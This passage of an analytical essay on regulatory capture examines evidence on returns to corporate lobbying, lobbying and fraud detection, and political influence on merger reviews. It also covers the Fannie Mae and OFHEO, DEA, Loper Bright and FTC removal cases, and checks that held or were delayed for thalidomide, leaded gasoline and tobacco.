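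This simple division measures the return on lobbying only if the companies would have got nothing without it. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) explains why Congress was already inclined to give companies something. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and the European Union had started to impose tariffs in response. Congress expected to save about $50 billion by repealing the subsidy, and companies competed to suggest tax breaks that would use up the money. Exporters with little money abroad lobbied for a different tax break and got one too.

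Companies with more to gain from the tax holiday probably lobbied harder for it, which would make lobbying look more profitable than it was. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues looked for differences in lobbying that were unrelated to the size of the gain. They used the ideology of each company's closest ally in Congress to predict the company's lobbying spending, reasoning that a company with a conservative ally would need to lobby less for a tax cut. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. Chen and colleagues consider this an upper bound, partly because lobbying in earlier years may also have helped.

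Even $32 per dollar is hard to interpret as a return on lobbying. The tax holiday was open to every company with foreign profits, whether or not it lobbied, so a company's own lobbying could increase its savings only by making the law more likely to pass or more generous. Comparing companies doesn't show how much lobbying did either of those things. The estimate is also reliable only if companies with conservative allies didn't differ in other ways that affected how much money they brought home.

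Both studies also looked only at a campaign that succeeded. In 2011 a coalition that included some of the country's largest companies lobbied for a second tax holiday. It spent $380,000 on two lobbying firms in nine months, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). The advocacy group Citizens for Tax Justice later reported that the coalition had suspended its lobbying without winning the holiday. If nine campaigns fail for each one that returns $220 per dollar, and all ten cost the same, the average return is $22 per dollar.

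### How a tiny effect can pay

Kang avoided this problem by including policies that failed. Of the 538 energy policies in the study, only 45 became law. Lobbying reports give a company's total spending but not how much went to each policy. Kang therefore grouped the main companies and trade associations into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) and built a model in which each coalition decides which policies to lobby on and how much to spend. By fitting the model to what the coalitions did and which policies passed, Kang estimated how much the policies were worth to them and how much their spending changed a policy's chance of passing.

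Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.054 percentage points, yet the coalitions earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent. These results are compatible because the policies were worth so much. If a policy is worth V to an industry, and spending s raises its chance of passing by Δp, then

return = (Δp × V − s) / s.

Suppose a policy is worth $800 million to an industry that spends $300,000 lobbying for it, and the lobbying raises the policy's chance of passing from 8 percent to 8.09 percent. The expected gain is 0.0009 × $800 million, or $720,000. Subtracting the $300,000 leaves $420,000, a return of 140 percent. The industry would break even if lobbying raised the chance by 0.0375 percentage points.

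These figures are close to Kang's averages for the coal coalition, which valued a policy at $802 million and spent $291,588 when it lobbied on one. The example uses 0.09 points because the return depends on the effect of one coalition's own money. Kang's average of 0.054 is smaller because it measures the combined effect of all the lobbying on a policy, after opponents have partly canceled each other out.

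The coal coalition lobbied on about 267 of the policies. If it shifted each policy's chances by 0.09 percentage points, it would change the outcome of one policy roughly every eight years. Its lobbying would almost certainly make no difference to a given bill, and anyone who followed only that bill would almost certainly conclude as much. The lobbying was still worthwhile for an industry that could afford to do it on hundreds of policies.

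Kang's estimates also suggest an answer to Tullock's puzzle. When a single coalition supports a policy that otherwise has no chance, spending $1,000 raises the policy's chance of passing by 0.005 points. Spending $3 million raises it by 0.05 points, so 3,000 times as much money has only ten times the effect. Companies can therefore earn a high average return and still have no reason to spend more, because the last dollar they spend brings back only about a dollar. But Kang's model assumes that companies stop at that point, so it can't show that they do.

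The estimates are also imprecise. The average value of a policy to the coal coalition could plausibly be anywhere from $195 million to $5.3 billion. Kang roughly checked the model against 27 policies with stated amounts of government spending, mostly for renewable energy. The spending averaged $736 million per policy, close to the model's estimate of $770 million for policies aimed directly at the renewables coalition.

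In Kang's main results, spending is much more effective at stopping a policy than at passing one. Spending $3 million against a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass lowers its chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, about 24 times the effect of spending the same amount in favor of a policy that would otherwise be certain to fail. Opponents have an advantage because they need to win at only one stage of the process, while supporters have to win at every stage. But Kang warns that the difference may disappear if the model relates spending to success in another way.

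The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied 98 policy issues and found that resources helped somewhat more when a group was defending existing policy. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports research on a climate bill that Congress considered in 2009, which found that companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. This is worrying for outside checks, because a firm that wants to avoid a new rule usually only needs Congress to do nothing.

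### Lobbying and the detection of fraud

In the years before it collapsed in an accounting scandal, Enron spent more than $5 million on lobbyists, partly to keep regulators away from its derivatives trading. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) examined 205 large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004 to test whether companies that lobby get away with fraud for longer. The frauds lasted an average of 711 days at companies that lobbied and 594 days at those that didn't. This gap of 117 days was only marginally significant, but it grew to about 300 days among companies of similar size in the same industry.

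Yu and Yu found that regulators were the first to detect 12 percent of the frauds at companies that lobbied and 19 percent at the others. They describe this as a 38 percent lower chance of detection by regulators, but it is based on about 8 cases in one group and 26 in the other. They found no significant difference in how often journalists, employees or others were the first to detect a fraud. We would expect this pattern if lobbying worked by influencing officials, though with so few cases it is weak evidence.

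The study doesn't do much to separate cause from selection. Companies that lobby may have more complicated businesses, which would make their frauds harder to find even if their lobbyists did nothing. Yu and Yu allow for differences in size and industry, but they have no source of variation in lobbying that is unrelated to fraud. They also compare companies with themselves over time and find that companies spent 29 percent more on lobbying while a fraud was going on. This comparison controls for permanent differences between companies, but a company that is inflating its profits may also be expanding and lobbying for ordinary reasons. The study necessarily leaves out frauds that were never caught, and if lobbying helped to hide those, its true effect is larger than the study suggests.

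Executives accused of fraud got milder penalties if their companies had made PAC contributions, according to research by Sarah Fulmer and April Knill described in Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters?* (2012). The contributions may not be the cause, because companies that contribute may differ in other ways from those that don't.

### Friends on the committee that oversees mergers

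Merger reviews are easier to study, because large mergers must undergo one whether or not the government suspects a problem. Companies have good reason to want a quick and favorable review, and *The Costs of M&A Antitrust Review and Acquirer Lobbying* (Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang, 2018) provides evidence that buyers lobby to manage the costs and risks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission conduct the reviews, and the House and Senate Judiciary Committees oversee both agencies.

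*Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) examined 1,013 mergers between 1998 and 2010 to test whether companies benefited from being headquartered in the state or district of a senior member of one of these committees. Among the mergers most likely to reduce competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in the seniority of the buyer's representatives was associated with a 12.1 percent higher probability of early clearance and a review about six days shorter.

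The results for companies being bought suggest that the politicians were doing what the companies wanted. Having a powerful representative made the review easier and faster if the company welcomed the merger, but harder and slower if it was fighting a hostile takeover. A politician who only wanted to protect local jobs would have had reason to resist both kinds of merger.

Companies in some states may propose better mergers, so Mehta and colleagues looked at what happened when a politician left one of the committees that oversee the antitrust agencies. They used 25 departures that probably had nothing to do with local mergers. In 23 cases the member moved to another committee, and in the other two the member died or fell ill. After a senior member left, companies in that member's area got worse results than similar companies elsewhere. A junior member's departure made no detectable difference.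 Having a representative on other powerful committees didn't help companies either.

This study separates cause from selection much better than the fraud study does, but it shows the effect of having a powerful representative, which depends mostly on where a company happens to be located. Mehta and colleagues also found that lobbying, contributions and earlier business ties were associated with better results, and that buyers' lobbying spending rose by 46 percent in the year of a merger. These are correlations, so the study is stronger evidence that politicians influence antitrust reviews than that companies pay them to do it.

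The agencies tried to block only 6 of the 1,013 mergers and imposed conditions on 48. Most of the others would probably have been approved without political help, so the help usually just meant faster approval. It mattered more if it spared an anticompetitive merger from conditions that would have protected customers, but the study can't show how often that happened.

Committee members can influence the officials reviewing a merger without contacting them, by holding hearings, pushing for new leadership at the agency or recommending a smaller budget. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that members of Congress who opposed something his agency was doing pressed him with phone calls, letters and hearings, and eventually threatened the agency's funding.

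## Changing the law, the budget or the regulator itself

The members of Congress who threatened Arthur Levitt's budget wanted his agency to drop particular actions. An industry with enough support in Congress can go further and get it to narrow an agency's powers or withhold its money. The industry can also move to a different regulator, have federal law override a stricter state law, or ask a court to rule that the agency never had the authority it claims. These methods work even when the agency's officials are honest, well informed and keen to act.

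### A regulator on a yearly allowance

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and either keep them or sell them to investors with a guarantee. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders came to own them. Investors lent to them at low interest rates because they expected the government to rescue the companies in a crisis. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to make sure the companies stayed financially sound.

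The 1992 law gave OFHEO weaker powers than bank regulators had. It fixed the companies' minimum capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything, at 2.5 percent of the assets they held and 0.45 percent of the mortgages they only guaranteed. For a $100,000 mortgage, a company needed $2,500 if it held the loan and $450 if it only guaranteed it, while a bank that kept the same mortgage generally needed $4,000. OFHEO couldn't raise these minimums on its own or wind up a company that failed. The two companies paid its costs, but Congress had to approve its budget every year, unlike the budgets of the main bank regulators. Anyone who wanted to pressure OFHEO could therefore go through the committees that write spending bills.

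In 2004, Fannie Mae's accounts were under investigation by its regulator, OFHEO. According to OFHEO's 2006 report on the investigation, senior managers told the company's lobbyists to use their ties to congressional staff to get Congress to request an inspector general's investigation of OFHEO. The lobbyists were also to get language into a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's funding until it had a new director.

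OFHEO finished its work anyway, and in September 2004 it reported that Fannie Mae had broken accounting rules. The chief executive had left by the end of the year. The company eventually lowered its reported past profits by $6.3 billion and paid a $400 million penalty.

Attempts to strengthen OFHEO were less successful. In July 2005 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that would have created a tougher regulator and forced the companies to hold fewer mortgages. The Associated Press reported in 2008 that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million for a campaign against the bill, aimed at Republican senators in their home states. The bill never reached the Senate floor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that the two companies reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008.

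The commission calculated that by the end of 2007 the companies owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital. In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with an agency that had more power and didn't depend on yearly appropriations. Less than six weeks later the new agency took control of both companies. The Treasury put about $190 billion into them, though it later received more than that in dividends.

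The evidence of action and intent is stronger here than in the case of the Minerals Management Service. However, the account of the spending bill comes from the agency under attack, and Fannie Mae settled without admitting or denying the findings. How much the companies changed the outcome is less clear. Politicians of both parties liked cheap mortgages, and the supporters of reform disagreed among themselves. In October 2005 the House passed a milder bill by 331 votes to 90, but the White House opposed it as too weak. OFHEO also relaxed a capital requirement it had imposed after the accounting scandals. It had made both companies hold 30 percent more capital than the legal minimum, but in March 2008 it cut this surplus to 20 percent so that they could buy more mortgages in a falling market.

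### Moving to another regulator

An American bank chooses its regulators when it chooses its charter. In the 2000s, a state-chartered bank answered to the state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A national bank answered to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A thrift, a savings bank that mostly makes home loans, could answer to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The comptroller's office and the thrift office were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, so they lost revenue when a large institution left. A Senate investigation found that one thrift, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the thrift office's revenue.

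Countrywide Financial was the country's largest mortgage lender. The comptroller supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. Countrywide offered option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that their debt grew. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), a study of bank supervision, summarizes the crisis commission's account of how Countrywide changed regulators. The comptroller was looking more closely at how Countrywide valued properties, and the Federal Reserve had voiced doubts about option mortgages. In March 2007 Countrywide turned its bank into a thrift, which brought the whole company under the Office of Thrift Supervision.

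The move also gave Countrywide one federal regulator instead of two, which is a legitimate reason to change charters. The switch probably contributed little to the company's collapse, because Countrywide had already made most of the loans that ruined it. By January 2008 it had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. But the case shows how easily a lender could leave its regulators just as they were becoming stricter.

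The thrift office's record did not improve. Washington Mutual's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation, which Agarwal and colleagues also cite, largely blamed the failure on delays in corrective action caused by inconsistent oversight by the thrift office and the FDIC. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the thrift office.

The two fee-funded agencies could also offer lenders freedom from state law. In 2002 Georgia passed a strict law against abusive mortgage lending. The next year, at the request of National City, an Ohio bank, the comptroller declared that national banks didn't have to obey it. In January 2004 the comptroller extended the exemption to most state limits on mortgage lending. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Some AI companies have sought preemption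 of state AI laws. JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a state charter to a national one in 2004, although a bank with branches in many states had other reasons to switch.

A reasonable argument for preemption is that one national rule costs less to follow than fifty. The comptroller also adopted a federal ban on making loans without regard to whether the borrower could repay. But preemption replaces many regulators with one, so a national bank's borrowers depend on how strictly that one enforces its rules, regardless of how strict Georgia's officials are.

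### One bank, two examiners

It is hard to prove that one regulator is softer than another when banks can choose between them. If state-chartered banks get better ratings than national banks, the state examiners may be lenient, or the banks may be healthier. In a 2014 journal article, Agarwal and colleagues found a way around this problem.

A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork let state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks. The turns last 12 months, or 18 for smaller banks. Each inspection ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and prevent it from opening branches.

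State examiners might visit a bank in 2001, federal examiners in 2002, and state examiners again in 2003. The visits follow a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor its condition determines who comes. Any one federal visit may fall in a bad year, but over thousands of visits, banks should be in no worse shape when federal examiners arrive than when state examiners do. Both groups also use the same rating system, so if one consistently gives the same banks worse ratings, it must be stricter.

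Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. Between 1996 and 2010 they made 62 percent of all downgrades, and 69 percent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

After a federal inspection, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, but their loan growth did not slow. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks were preparing for the stricter examiners, the ratings understate the gap in strictness.

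Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether lenient ratings did harm, since the federal examiners might have been too strict. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Banks whose federal ratings had been worse than their state ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a likelihood about 40 percent higher. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, which relied on a calendar, because no such schedule determined which states had lenient examiners.

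The study attributes the gap more to local economic conditions and to examiners' limited training and experience than to capture. State examiners were particularly lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably because they didn't want to threaten local jobs and lending. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners. Corruption convictions did not predict leniency, and states whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter. This fits the finding that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies against the agency had been tough enforcers.

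These tests of capture are rough, because a bank can influence a state agency by threatening to change its charter, which would not show up in corruption convictions or examiners' résumés. State examiners were about 30 percent more lenient toward banks one standard deviation larger than average. Larger banks pay the states higher fees and can more easily afford to leave, but they also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the result has several possible explanations. The cause of the gap is much less certain than the gap itself. The 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* said that capture could explain some of the differences between states, while the later version found no support for corruption.

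Banks can benefit from this leniency without having caused it. States where examiners were softer than their federal counterparts also attracted more new banks. The study shows that two agencies can apply the same rules very differently, which gives a bank good reason to care who regulates it. It doesn't settle how the thrift office compares with the states, because their ratings were not reliably different once the researchers compared each bank with itself.

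### The 2016 drug enforcement law

The Food and Drug Administration had approved OxyContin, but the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) policed how opioids got from factories to pharmacies. Every wholesaler needs a DEA registration and has to report suspicious orders, such as a small-town pharmacy asking for ten times its usual number of pills. To revoke a registration, the DEA normally has to hold a hearing first, and the process may take years. In an emergency it can suspend the registration first and hold the hearing later. In 2012 it used this power to stop a Cardinal Health warehouse in Florida from shipping controlled drugs, and a federal judge refused to block the suspension.

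Until 2016 the law let the DEA use this emergency power when it found "an imminent danger to the public health or safety", but did not define the phrase. The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act defined it as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse would occur without the suspension. Wholesalers don't deal with patients, so it is hard to show that one warehouse poses an immediate threat. By the time the DEA has found a suspicious pattern in a company's records, the pills have usually left the warehouse. The act also let companies facing an ordinary revocation submit a plan to correct their mistakes, and required the DEA to consider it.

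The Washington Post and the television program 60 Minutes reported in October 2017 that the drug industry had spent $102 million lobbying Congress on this bill and other legislation between 2014 and 2016. A former DEA lawyer who had gone to work for the industry helped write an early version of the bill. In 2014 Joseph Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA office responsible for diverted drugs, told congressional staff that the bill would protect companies under investigation. Two of its sponsors, Tom Marino and Marsha Blackburn, then asked for an inspector general to investigate him, a tactic Fannie Mae's lobbyists had used against OFHEO ten years earlier. Rannazzisi lost his position in 2015. The bill passed both chambers in 2016 without a recorded vote against it, and President Barack Obama signed it.

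The sponsors said they were trying to help patients. Marino argued that people in pain needed reliable access to their medicine, and that the DEA should work with companies instead of treating them as enemies. Senator Orrin Hatch, who negotiated the final text, pointed out that companies couldn't know what they had to do if the standard was undefined. He added that the DEA and the Justice Department had supplied the disputed wording, and that either could have objected before the bill passed.

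Hatch's last point is the strongest, because it is hard to accuse Congress of weakening an agency that agreed to the terms. But the DEA had opposed earlier versions for years and agreed only after its leadership changed, so it may have agreed because it expected to lose. The DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, wrote in 2017 that it would be hard to design a more effective way than this law to end emergency suspensions of wholesalers and manufacturers.

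The act can't explain why the DEA had already become less aggressive. According to the Post, emergency suspensions of all kinds of registrants fell from 65 in fiscal 2011 to nine in 2014, two years before the act passed. The act's later effect is also hard to isolate. In May 2018 the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, but a judge temporarily blocked the order and the agency withdrew it. The DEA didn't order the revocation of the company's registration until May 2023. Much of that delay came after the DEA's own judge recommended revocation in 2019, and the act didn't cause that part. The campaign for the bill is well documented and the act weakened a rule, so this is a good candidate for corrosive capture, but the record doesn't show how many shipments the old standard would have stopped.

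### Who decides what the law means

A company can also argue in court that its regulator has misread the law. This became easier on June 28, 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, named after the oil company, judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

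*Loper Bright* does not always help industry, because the deference it ended could also protect lenient rules. In the Chevron case, the Environmental Protection Agency had let companies treat a whole plant as a single source of pollution, which made it easier to add new equipment without a strict permit. An environmental group sued, and Chevron won because the Court deferred to the agency. Today the group could ask a judge to ignore the agency's view. If an industry has captured an agency, *Loper Bright* removes the deference that protected the industry's favorite interpretations.

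Industry still has the advantage in most lawsuits of this kind. A company that must obey a rule can nearly always sue over it, while a public interest group has to show that the rule injures somebody it represents. Companies also have more money for lawyers. And when an agency declines to act, its critics often have nothing to challenge. The ruling is therefore more useful against strict rules than against neglect, the form that corrosive capture often takes.

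The early evidence is disputed. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, which is critical of the ruling, found that agencies won 57 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent under the old doctrine. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) notes that the lower figure covers the first fourteen months, and treats the decline as a sign that judges are doing their job. But a Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent" so far. Win rates may also miss the most important effect, because agencies that expect stricter judges may write more cautious rules and go on winning as often as before.

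The ruling may also make victories last longer, whichever side wins them. Under the old doctrine, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of a law with another. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, the legal scholars Lisa Bressman and Kevin Stack studied regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under that doctrine between 2004 and 2024, and found that agencies rarely changed their interpretations afterwards. Now, once a court has settled the best meaning of a law, an agency generally can't adopt a different one unless Congress changes the text.

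### Who can fire the regulator

In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave similar protection to the members of dozens of other commissions. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming that they had done anything wrong. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling what remained of the 1935 decision.

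The ruling formally covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire the members of dozens of commissions without cause. The dissent's list of agencies at risk includes those that oversee nuclear power and dangerous consumer products. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal in a separate case the same day.

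Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the majority that commissioners who are independent of the president still face political pressure, and that their independence often leads to "increased subservience to congressional direction." The merger study by Mehta and colleagues gives this some support, since companies with powerful representatives got easier antitrust reviews. However, the study did not separate the FTC's reviews from the Justice Department's, and presidents could already fire the Justice Department's antitrust chief, so presidential control evidently doesn't prevent congressional influence.

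The power to fire commissioners at will could help a president who wants to free a commission from its industry's influence. Carter could make Alfred Kahn chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, but he could not fire the other members for favoring the airlines. A president also answers to the whole country, so has less reason than a committee chair to protect one local employer.

But an industry that wants to stop an investigation may now need to persuade only the president. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that protection from removal had kept presidents from using commissions to punish enemies and "grant favors to allies". Few people would change their vote for president over a merger or a product recall, so a president may lose little support by granting such a favor. The public may also be less likely to hear about it. Commissioners from the minority party can inform reporters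 and legislators about what an agency is doing by publishing dissents, but a president who can fire them can put a stop to this.

Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be in office before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote that includes members of the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. That would benefit an industry that mainly wants to avoid regulation, since a few empty seats would be enough to prevent any new rule.

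## Checks that held, and what made the difference

Blocking new rules doesn't help a company that already needs permission to sell its product. In September 1960, the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the sedative thalidomide, but never got it. The makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes, by contrast, were already selling their products when scientists began to warn about them, and the government took about half a century to impose serious limits.

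### Thalidomide

Thalidomide had been on sale in Germany since about 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA had about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, some of them half-time. It gave the thalidomide application to Frances Kelsey, who had started work the month before. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors expected the drug, a sleeping pill, to be an easy case for a beginner.

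The law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. A reviewer could prevent this by writing to the company that its application was incomplete and explaining what was missing. When the company submitted more material, the reviewer could do the same again. Kelsey could therefore keep thalidomide off the market by finding real gaps in Merrell's evidence before each deadline, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous.

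Merrell's evidence had plenty of gaps. The company had sent reports from about 30 doctors, most of them closer to testimonials than to studies. The FDA's chemist, who could read German, found mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that the drug might have seemed safe in animals only because they absorbed very little of it.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had evidently seen the letter too, but hadn't mentioned it in several phone calls. Kelsey then asked what the drug might do to a fetus over several months. Merrell would not run a study but offered to add a warning to the label. The company kept pressing her, partly because it wanted the drug on the market by Christmas, its best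 season for sedatives.

On November 29, 1961, the German manufacturer told Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide because of reports of birth defects. Murray told Kelsey the next day. But Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell did not withdraw its own application until March 1962. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies and 17 American ones, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The worldwide total was probably more than 10,000.

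The United States still had thalidomide cases because the law controlled sales much more tightly than testing. Merrell had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, and told many of them that approval was close and that they needn't bother much with records. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors until April 1962. In about half of the 17 known American cases, the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought there might be other cases, since the records were poor and nobody knew how many miscarriages the drug had caused.

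Congress had argued for years over a bill to strengthen the drug laws. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and the opposition collapsed. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on October 10, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA's failure to respond no longer counted as approval. Doctors also had to get patients' consent before testing an unapproved drug on them, with some exceptions.

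Kelsey's refusal involved some luck. She had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects, and the news from Germany surprised her. A less careful reviewer might have accepted the warning label. The power to block drugs can also harm patients by keeping good ones from them. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. Other researchers replied that the number had started to fall before the law passed.

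### Leaded gasoline

American refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking and let carmakers build more efficient engines. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that was making the additive. The Surgeon General called a conference the following May, where the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that lead from exhaust might slowly poison the public. A committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban but wanted the government to keep studying the question.

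Instead, most of the research over the next 40 years came from Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. The lead industry largely paid for his laboratory. Kehoe argued that everybody naturally had some lead in their body and that it did no harm below a fairly high level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no connection to the industry, argued that Kehoe had confused what was typical with what was natural. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

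In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency proposed limits in 1972 but didn't adopt them until an environmental group sued and a court gave it 30 days to decide. In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of their gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

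Ethyl and other companies sued. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington had to decide how much proof the EPA needed to restrict lead in gasoline. The companies argued that the agency had to prove that lead from gasoline alone caused actual harm. This would have been nearly impossible because people also took in lead from food, some small children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood had the same effect wherever it came from. If the law had required separate proof for each source, the sources together could have poisoned a child without the EPA being able to restrict any of them.

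In 1974, a three-judge panel sided with the companies, two to one. The full court reversed that decision five to four, holding that a significant risk of harm was enough and that the EPA could consider all the sources together. The majority gave "great deference" to the agency's reading of the law, which judges no longer give since *Loper Bright*. But the majority also thought that the ordinary meaning of "endanger" supported the agency.

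The companies tried again when Ronald Reagan took office. In 1981 a White House task force on regulatory relief chose the lead rule for review. In February 1982, as Whittemore recounts in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*, the EPA asked whether it should relax the limits for all refiners or only for small ones, which already had easier limits. But a national health survey had found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. This made it much harder to argue that lead from exhaust barely entered the body. Large refiners that had already invested in making unleaded gasoline also didn't want their smaller competitors to get special treatment.

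In October 1982 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in gasoline. The old limit was an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all gasoline, leaded and unleaded. A refiner selling 100 gallons could therefore use 50 grams of lead whatever the mix, and could put more into each leaded gallon as drivers switched to unleaded. The new limit was 1.1 grams per leaded gallon. If half of the 100 gallons were leaded, the refiner could use 55 grams, but if a quarter were, it could use only 27.5.

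Small refiners challenged the new rule in court. The court struck down a temporary limit because the EPA hadn't given proper notice of it, but upheld the permanent one. Judge Wald wrote for the court that the evidence would have justified banning lead from gasoline altogether.

The 1982 rule worked less well than the EPA had hoped. When it announced new limits in March 1985, the EPA said it now expected refiners to use 67 percent more lead in 1988 than it had predicted, partly because many drivers were putting leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded. It cut the limit to 0.1 grams starting in 1986. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, says the industry tried to reverse the phase-down for the third time in 1985, after attempts in 1978 and 1982. Congress banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles starting in 1996.

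The first binding limit came 48 years after the 1925 conference, or eight years after Patterson's paper if the earlier warnings seem too speculative to count. The delay did great harm. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, much of it from gasoline, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. Late in the phase-down, in the May 1985 issue of the EPA's magazine, the agency's experts predicted that the new limit would protect 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone.

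### Tobacco

By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to be smokers than other patients. In 1953 researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on mice gave them tumors. That December the heads of the big American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to a public relations firm. In January 1954 they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would cooperate with health authorities and pay for research into smoking. For decades afterward, they used that research to suggest that it was still unclear whether smoking caused cancer. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo describing the strategy.

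Doubt about thalidomide kept it off the American market, but doubt also helped cigarette companies keep selling their product. They only had to make the evidence against smoking look too uncertain to act on, without convincing anyone that smoking was safe.

In 1964 the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then tried to require strong warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress overrode the commission in 1965, requiring a milder warning only on packs and preventing the states from requiring a different one. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from radio and television in 1971. The industry gave them up more willingly than one might expect, partly because stations that ran them also had to broadcast free messages against smoking.

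Smokers' lawsuits against the tobacco companies failed for 40 years, largely because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi avoided this problem by suing for the money it had spent on treating sick smokers. Other states did the same, and internal documents emerged that showed how much the companies had known. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, give up billboards, stop marketing to young people and shut down their joint research council. The settlement placed real limits on the industry, but it also created a barrier to entry by encouraging states to collect payments from small manufacturers that hadn't joined, so that those manufacturers couldn't undercut the large ones.

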